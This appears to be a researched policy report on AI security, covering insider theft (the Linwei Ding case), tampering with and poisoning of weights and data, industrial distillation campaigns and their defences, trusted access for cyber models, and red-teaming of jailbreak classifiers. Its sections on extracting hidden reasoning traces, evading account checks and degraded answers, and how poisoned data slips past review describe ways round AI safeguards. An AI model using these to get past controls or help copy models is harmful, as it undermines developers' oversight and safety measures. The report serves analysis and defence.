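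The experts agreed that compartments were essential but disagreed about the physical measures. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies thought companies could not keep states out without them. Compartments also hinder research, since new ideas often come from combining old ones. Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, whatever the exit procedure. Confidentiality agreements may deter them from passing it on, but a company will struggle to prove that a former employee shared an idea in a private conversation.

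A product can reveal some of the methods behind it. For example, once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, rivals know the approach works and can try to reproduce it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore suggest considering how long a secret is likely to last before spending much to protect it. They take no position on which methods companies should keep secret or publish.

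### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that turns thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but contained no model weights.

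While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told investors he could copy and modify Google's technology. In December 2023 he downloaded the documents to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later. The Wire China reports that Google alerted the FBI and that officers broke down Ding's door on 6 January 2024, about twenty months after the uploads began.

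In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer had argued he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

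On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports a $2,500 fine, although Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. In October the US government sanctioned Ding's company and four Chinese investment entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

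The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is hardly reassuring, because it still went on for about a year at Google, which has a large security team. Ding also advertised what he had, and a more careful thief might never be discovered. Checks on departing staff would have come too late, since he had uploaded the documents months before he resigned. Google would have had to detect the uploads themselves. The sentence may not deter many people either, since it was light compared with the maximum of ten years for each theft count.

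### Tampering with weights, data and code

An insider may also tamper with a model's weights, training data or code. Developers look for such changes with digital signatures, human review and records of where each file came from.

To sign a model's weights, the developer computes their fingerprint (a hash) and signs it with a private key. Before a server loads the weights, it computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one weight since the signing, the check fails. It doesn't detect changes made before the signing or by someone who has the private key. Thiergart and colleagues would also allow only tested and signed code on machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights, and ban interactive programming there. They warn that current hardware can't stop an attacker from combining several approved operations to get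 data out.

Code review should catch a malicious change before anyone signs it. Anthropic planned to make review mandatory for production code. But a skilled saboteur will disguise the change as an ordinary mistake, and reviewers miss many of those. Developers increasingly use AI models as reviewers, and Thiergart and colleagues expect attackers to write code designed to fool these models.

A provenance record lists the source code and build system used to produce a program. Anthropic planned to require these records for software packages, to make programs of unknown origin easier to notice. RAND's level 4 for training methods adds reproducible builds, in which separate machines turn the same source code into identical programs. A mismatch suggests that somebody has tampered with one of the machines. Comparing builds doesn't reveal malicious source code, because every machine will produce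 the same malicious program from it.

Training data is the hardest to check because there is so much of it. Suppose an attacker has poisoned one document in every 100,000, and reviewers read a random sample of 10,000. The chance that the sample contains no poisoned document at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore want software to screen all outside data in a separate holding area, and people to review what it flags. They concede that the best detectors available are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If poisoned data got through, the resulting model would still carry a valid signature and a complete provenance record, because the developer really did train it.

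### The dispute over ASL-3 and insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers threats from some employees but not all. Until 14 May 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Because the definition is based on access rather than skill, an engineer who could request two hours of access to fix a crash would count as sophisticated even if she knew nothing about espionage.

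Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were a likelier route to mass misuse than theft, and that the danger from models able to automate junior research work lay mainly in sabotage by the models themselves. It also reasoned that employees didn't change the overall risk much because few of them could steal the weights. This last argument is weak because a single employee who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded copy, so the company needs each of those few people to be very unlikely to do it.

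The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* raised a different problem with the definition. Technicians and managers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft can access machines that process Anthropic's weights. If they count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion covers many people at companies that may compete with Anthropic. If they don't, Anthropic had promised strong protection against them, and the critic doubted that it could protect the weights from a team free to open the machines.

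An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and could not explain why the policy was worded more broadly. He read the standard as covering threats from cloud staff without that authorisation, and believed Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he didn't know every detail of how the company had checked its partners' controls.

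Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed to prevent Amazon's own staff from accessing customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. The review is good evidence that a technician could not simply log in, but weaker evidence that the system would withstand a team that attacks the chips directly. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks from what their security features are meant to stop.

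The critic's case therefore looks stronger on physical attacks than on ordinary access by cloud staff. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard on partners' machines, so the company should have relevant evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

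## Stopping competitors from copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights or recruiting an insider. It opens accounts as a customer would, sends the model a huge number of prompts, and trains its own model on the answers. A cap on outgoing data does little to stop this, because the competitor is taking the same text the developer sells.

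### How distillation works

The competitor starts with a model of its own, the student, and picks a stronger one to copy, the teacher. It writes prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as fixing faults in software, and saves the teacher's answers. It throws out the bad ones and trains the student to predict the rest, one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

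−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …,

where p is the probability the student gives each token after reading everything before it. The total falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

A teacher model can also supply practice tasks and grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models, and Anthropic says such companies also collect tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

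A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs learns to imitate the teacher's behaviour but gets none of its weights, architecture or training methods. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing power it has for training. The copier also needs a fairly capable model to begin with, and gets only an approximation of the abilities it asked about, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once.

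Developers routinely distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its larger Gemini models into faster, cheaper Gemini Flash models. Academics also distil commercial models for research. A company that owns the teacher model has an advantage over outsiders because it can train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, not just on the token it chose.

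Firms and lawyers disagree about when distillation becomes an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines the illicit kind as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation, typically using fake accounts and stolen payment cards. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to the word "theft" because the copier never breaks into the developer's systems. It also rules out copyright claims, because distillation can't copy a model's software code. The remaining grounds for complaint are fraud and breach of the terms of service, which are wrongs whatever one thinks of distillation. A company that paid under its own name and trained a rival model on the answers might break its contract, but its conduct wouldn't fit Anthropic's definition.

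### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and said the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction.

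The companies allegedly sent requests through several routes at once, including the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and resellers whose systems hide the customer's identity. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market proxy services that get around American companies' regional restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. The copiers tested whether the developer had started degrading the quality of its answers.

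For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models and the skills they say each company copied, but provide no account records or traffic data that an outsider could check. The advisory also says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used the American models for later versions of V3, but the advisory doesn't explain the discrepancy.

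The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, which they infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. The scale shows how much text the companies collected, but not how good their models would have been without it. The agencies have a stronger case that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading, if that figure leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data.

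China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes much more detail than the agencies. In February 2026 it reported over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies, with what it called high confidence. The seven included Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies had not named, but not StepFun. Anthropic gave traffic counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the table adds a daily average, which assumes the first two counts cover all of May, June and July.

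| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

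These counts measure traffic, and not all of it directly became training data. Over ten days, for example, Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did much the same to some users of coding tools.

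The relaying harmed people with no stake in the rivalry between the companies. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers exposed passwords, internal documents and surveillance data to an American company they probably didn't know was involved.

Anthropic notes that OpenAI has also drawn attention to distillation since early 2025 and that Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026. But the counts in the table are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't easily check how it linked the accounts to each firm.

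### Finding the accounts

Anthropic's regional restrictions are meant to keep Chinese companies from opening accounts, but proxy services open them using false names and stolen cards. When Anthropic sees signs of reselling or of connections from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts whose holders don't provide it. Identity checks work less well against stolen API keys, because the account behind the key belongs to a real customer.

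Limiting each account's usage doesn't solve the problem either. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. A software company running coding agents could plausibly send that many from one account. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of them sending similar prompts. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.

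Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in ordinary customers' requests to hide the distillation. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the traffic so that it can act against all the accounts together.

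Banning accounts quickly also helps. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's defences. An account sending 850 requests a day would send about 70 in two hours, so a distiller who wanted 10,000 exchanges would use up about 140 accounts. That is inconvenient, but a network with thousands of accounts could easily supply them.

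Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract a model's reasoning. They reportedly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests by mistake, but attacks may be rare too, so many of the blocked requests could still be legitimate. If 1,000 of every million requests were extraction attempts and the classifiers caught them all, a 0.1% false-positive rate would mean that they also blocked about 1,000 legitimate requests, half of the total blocked. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with such low error rates, to make repeated attempts expensive. Customers whose legitimate requests are blocked by mistake are charged too. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also get tighter usage limits.

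The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training a copy. This avoids alerting the distillers. But the agencies also report that distillers check for degraded answers, and an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Distillers want this reasoning trace more than the answer because a student model can learn the intermediate steps from it. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of the trace. In an experiment reported by 许, a student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

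The summaries lowered the student's score by 8.6 percentage points. That is more than half of the gain from distillation if the student scored 65% beforehand, but less than a third if it scored 50%.

Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation, so Anthropic's API returns a summary along with a protected reference to the full reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek found that they could save the reference, start a new session and get Claude to turn it back into readable text. Others told Claude to write its reasoning in the answer, or to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. One company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

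In response, Anthropic stopped API accounts created after 31 August 2026 from editing the earlier parts of a conversation on its newer models. It also stopped older models from reading newer models' traces. The changes force some honest developers to rewrite their software.

*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that researchers at Xint had found a related flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Because a trace can leak through the least protected model that can read it, a developer has to check every model and feature that handles traces.

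### Measuring whether the defences work

A developer can't tell from the number of blocked requests how much a distiller learned from the rest. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's report instead counted a distillation attack as successful only if the attacker obtained roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and used them to make a model clearly better at high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology.

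To simulate an attack, Anthropic then trained base models (models without the later training that makes them useful assistants) on transcripts from its live service and measured how much its defences reduced the improvement. One defence was summarising the reasoning. The other was paraphrasing the comments a model writes between actions, such as opening a file and running a test, because these comments can reveal nearly as much as the reasoning trace. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites comments of 50 to 500 tokens in a shorter form.

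With the defences on, student models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. This is possibly because a biology answer has to contain the facts the customer asked for, so hiding the model's reasoning protects less of the valuable content. The biology result weakens the safety argument, since developers worry most about what an unguarded model could do in that field.

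The trial is better evidence than a count of banned accounts because it measures the result the attacker wants. But a distiller with other training methods, or many more transcripts, might get better results than Anthropic got with its student models. The defences applied only to Claude Fable 5 at the time, and a bug weakened the paraphrasing on one part of the service for a few days after launch. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them. According to the US agencies, Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

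In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence suggests distillers now collect around 90 to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

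That is a big drop, but it doesn't show that attacks now fail by the August definition. If a company used to collect 10 million transcripts, a hundredfold cut would still leave it with 100,000, ten times Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't detect, so the real drop would be smaller than the measured one if a distiller were using a new, unnoticed method.

### Conversations sold by third parties

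A company can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Some proxy services and apps save their users' exchanges, often without telling them, and sell the transcripts. SenseTime used such transcripts, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests that MiniMax wanted the transcripts.

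Account checks can't stop someone who buys conversations from a reseller and never contacts the developer. These conversations are also hard to spot as they happen, because real people wrote the prompts for their own purposes. Hiding the model's reasoning still helps, since a reseller can't sell a reasoning trace that the customer never saw. A developer can also look for the resellers, and sharing information with rivals helps it find them. Some of the accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying one proxy network may expose several distillers.

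Sharing also matters because distillers look for the easiest target. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If only one developer improves its defences, much of the distillation will move to other developers' models. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos 5 model, which is not available to the general public, but few companies can afford to protect a model by not selling it.

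### Do the copies lack safeguards?

Anthropic's main safety argument is that distilled models have the original's abilities without its protections. This is clearly true of filters and account checks, which run on the developer's servers and can't be copied by training on the model's outputs. It is less clear for refusals, since a model trained on transcripts that include them could learn to refuse too, but a distiller has little reason to keep unhelpful answers in the training data.

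A company that distills a model can add its own safeguards. Anthropic wrote in September that its safeguards "do not transfer" to a distilled model. Its October wording is more careful and rightly holds the companies responsible, saying that they have in practice released such models without proportionally robust safeguards. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made the harsher accusation that distillers can deliberately strip out protections. He also said that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

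In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation from a frontier model could help a student model towards dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the transcripts contained little about either subject. This happened because the student had learned to reason better in general. The finding strengthens the safety argument, since blocking questions about weapons would not be enough to keep a distilled model harmless.

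But better reasoning would have the same effect if a company achieved it through its own research. Distillation adds danger by getting a company there sooner and more cheaply, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much sooner. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a separate question. If distillation saves a few months, stopping it gives defenders a few more months to prepare, which is useful but less than the talk of theft implies.

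### How much of the concern is commercial

Some of this effort plainly protects commercial interests. Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation does not mention safeguards, so it would still cover a company that secretly copied Claude and then safeguarded the copy perfectly. Anthropic's list of high-risk skills includes coding, which matters for hacking but is also one of the main things its customers pay for. A defence that protects coding ability therefore serves both safety and commercial purposes, and the August trial can't separate the two.

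Distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic says that it gave up meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens by turning them away, and that doing nothing would have been easier. This is evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but not that its motive is safety, since a company might well give up some sales to keep a more valuable lead over its competitors.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the US government has its own reason to act, which is to keep copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Anthropic's report describes a user it thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who analysed surveillance footage with what looked like Moonshot's model but was really Claude. The user's requests were relayed to Claude rather than answered by a distilled copy, so better account controls would address this case more directly than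 hiding Claude's reasoning would.

Government action may not change much. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan the U.S. government announced in the spring would frighten Chinese companies. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has recorded, run by Alibaba, was under way in the months that followed.

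## Controlling who may use a model and for what

People who want to misuse a model can open an account, or take over somebody else's, and ask the model for help, so they don't usually need to steal or copy it. Developers put several layers of checks between such a request and a harmful answer, and each layer misses different kinds of misuse.

### One request, five layers

A customer needs an account before they can ask Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, to turn a recently patched browser flaw into a working attack. Account and identity checks are based on who the customer is, so they can stop a banned organisation or a person with a stolen payment card even if every request looks innocent. They do little against stolen keys. In a case Anthropic described in September, criminals stole a company's AI key from one of its software suppliers and used it for about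 three weeks to attack other organisations.

The next safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is good at taking context into account. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a technical question. The model refused the later requests because of what the user had already assembled through the earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9% of harmful test questions through the API and 98.5% in the company's own app. That is 31 failures per thousand questions through the API and 15 in the app, and a good jailbreak would raise those numbers.

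A jailbreak that stops the model from refusing must still get past the classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers for hacking work in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. If the probe flags one conversation in fifty, the second model, which is larger and takes more compute to run, has to read only that one. When a request is blocked in one of Anthropic's apps, the app sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user.

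Classifiers can be slow to flag misuse during a long task. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. A user might therefore get some useful work out of the model before being blocked.

In the fourth layer, the developer reviews conversations after they end. No customer is waiting for an answer, so the developer can use slower, more accurate monitors and compare requests across days and accounts. This can reveal an attack whose separate steps all look like routine programming, but it can't undo help the model has already given.

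Finally, the developer can close the account or report the user to the authorities. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). A ban stops all requests from an account, including ones that no filter would recognise as harmful. The owner can try to open another account, but the police can pursue the person. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Most came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. There is no equivalent list of known hacking requests, so investigators have to reconstruct a hacking campaign before the developer can report it.

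### What has got through

Anthropic's September report describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products could no longer detect it. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

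Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one attack, the criminals used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A review that takes a day would be too slow to stop such an attack, though it might help protect later victims.

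All the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found none involving Fable or its sister model Mythos. This is only mildly encouraging, because Fable had been available for less than three months and hackers have little reason to prefer it, since those who trigger its classifiers get help from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is.

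Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, according to its safety roadmap. The system will start with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products.

### One set of weights, two products

Trusted access means giving vetted users abilities that the developer blocks for the general public. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone, with extra classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry. It lifts the relevant safeguards on Mythos 5, which it initially offered only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations that defend widely used software.

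Anthropic restricted the previous model in the series, Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 is slightly stronger. In one test, Anthropic gave models known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked them to build a working exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so a success was not a complete attack on a real user. A Glasswing member gets Mythos 5's full ability, while a Fable 5 customer who triggers the classifiers gets roughly that of Opus 4.8.

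People can therefore still get hacking help despite Fable 5's classifiers. When Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards, the attacker got the model to complete 57% of a set of short hacking tasks. The stricter classifiers mostly keep attackers from using the hacking ability that Fable 5 has beyond Opus 4.8's. That is a reasonable goal if Opus 4.8 is already on sale, but a much more modest one than preventing misuse.

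The split lets Anthropic be stricter with some users than with others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that partners in Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. The filters on Fable 5 might have blocked much of that work. The case for restricting Mythos 5 would be weaker if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, by a security blogger, argues that they can get it from freely available models such as GLM 5.3, but gives no test results to support this.

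Customers with trusted access also become valuable targets. An outsider who hijacks an exempt customer's AI agent through prompt injection might get help that the outsider's own account would never receive. Anthropic considers this route extremely unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. It argues that criminals already have a financial reason to hijack agents for free computing, and nobody seems to have done so on a large scale. But the lack of mass hijacking is limited evidence about a targeted attack, because a criminal who wants free computing needs to hijack many agents with little effort, while someone who wants a forbidden answer may need only one.

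### Vetted researchers at OpenAI and Google

Security researchers need trusted access because defence and attack often involve the same work. For example, a researcher may check that an update fixes a flaw by writing a program that exploits the flaw.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with a request for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software vulnerability. The ordinary model refuses to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable software versions. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the exploit and instructions for using it, but refuses to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, also builds the tools for the live attack. OpenAI mainly trained this version to refuse less, not to be much better at hacking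 than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program.

| Programme | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | General models with looser limits on authorised defensive work | Identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal declarations |
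| Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations doing authorised security work | Specialised models for finding flaws, confirming exploits and testing security | The same kinds of checks |
| Fairwind | Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners | Advanced Gemini models that find and fix flaws | Background checks on organisations, which must also track their employees' use |

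The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* reports that only Red members could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model OpenAI introduced with the new tiers. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely, and does not approve everyone. It also restricts its most capable general model, GPT-6 Astra. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had limited the released version to defensive security work and would open the model's advanced functions in stages through Daybreak.

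Google began more cautiously. In July it reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners without publishing how it chose them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google later opened Fairwind to the wider group in the table, according to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. An approved organisation may give access only to its own teams working on cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

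Google relies on its customers for part of the monitoring. An employer knows what its staff should be working on, so it may notice sooner than Google would if an engineer attacks a company outside their assigned work. Employee tracking doesn't help when the employer itself misuses the model, so the background check matters more in that case.

The companies also differ on resale. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* told customers to use their access only for internal security work and not connect it to products for their own clients. OpenAI later let approved companies build the models into products and services they sell, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. This brings the technology to many organisations without a security team, but OpenAI must rely on the reseller to know who the final customer is. Google still bans partners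 from sharing or selling access.

The hardest thing to establish is whether a user has permission to attack a particular system, and neither kind of vetting does this. A model may have a server's address without having access to the contract between the server's owner and the tester. OpenAI says it needs more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether their work is authorised before it widens access. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should make an honest researcher's agent less likely to enter somebody else's network, but it is less useful against a dishonest researcher who gives the model a false scope. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI at first released the model to only a small number of approved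 customers.

### How well the classifiers hold

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company built its first classifiers for biological weapons. The company sorted uses of its models into those it prohibited, those it clearly permitted, and those that could be legitimate but could also help with weapons. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models to tell them apart. The classifiers check both the user's messages and Claude's answers.

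The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards on nearly any question. Experts had told Anthropic that making such weapons is a long process with many chances to fail, so a model would be most dangerous if it could help repeatedly. The company therefore worries less about single facts that are easy to find. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in part, arguing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that somebody who has solved every problem but one might get what they need from a single conversation. His objection seems right for a skilled group, but less so for the beginners the 2025 safeguards were meant to stop.

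When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations, then train the classifiers on them. The company expects this to take days to weeks. The method works well against similar attacks but less well against unfamiliar ones.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had several groups attack its hacking classifiers. Some tested Fable itself, and others mostly tested Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

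| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
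| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one method, about five on another | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |

The public bounty was a weaker test than its 100,000 attempts make it seem. Anthropic estimates that the attempts took about 1,000 hours in total, or 36 seconds each on average. Participants also could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

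The private bounty leaves a lot of uncertainty too. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of 2,000 failures in a row would be

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%,

so the result doesn't rule out a success rate that high. An attacker who could make 10,000 attempts at the same rate would almost certainly succeed. In practice attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures, which makes the defender's position worse.

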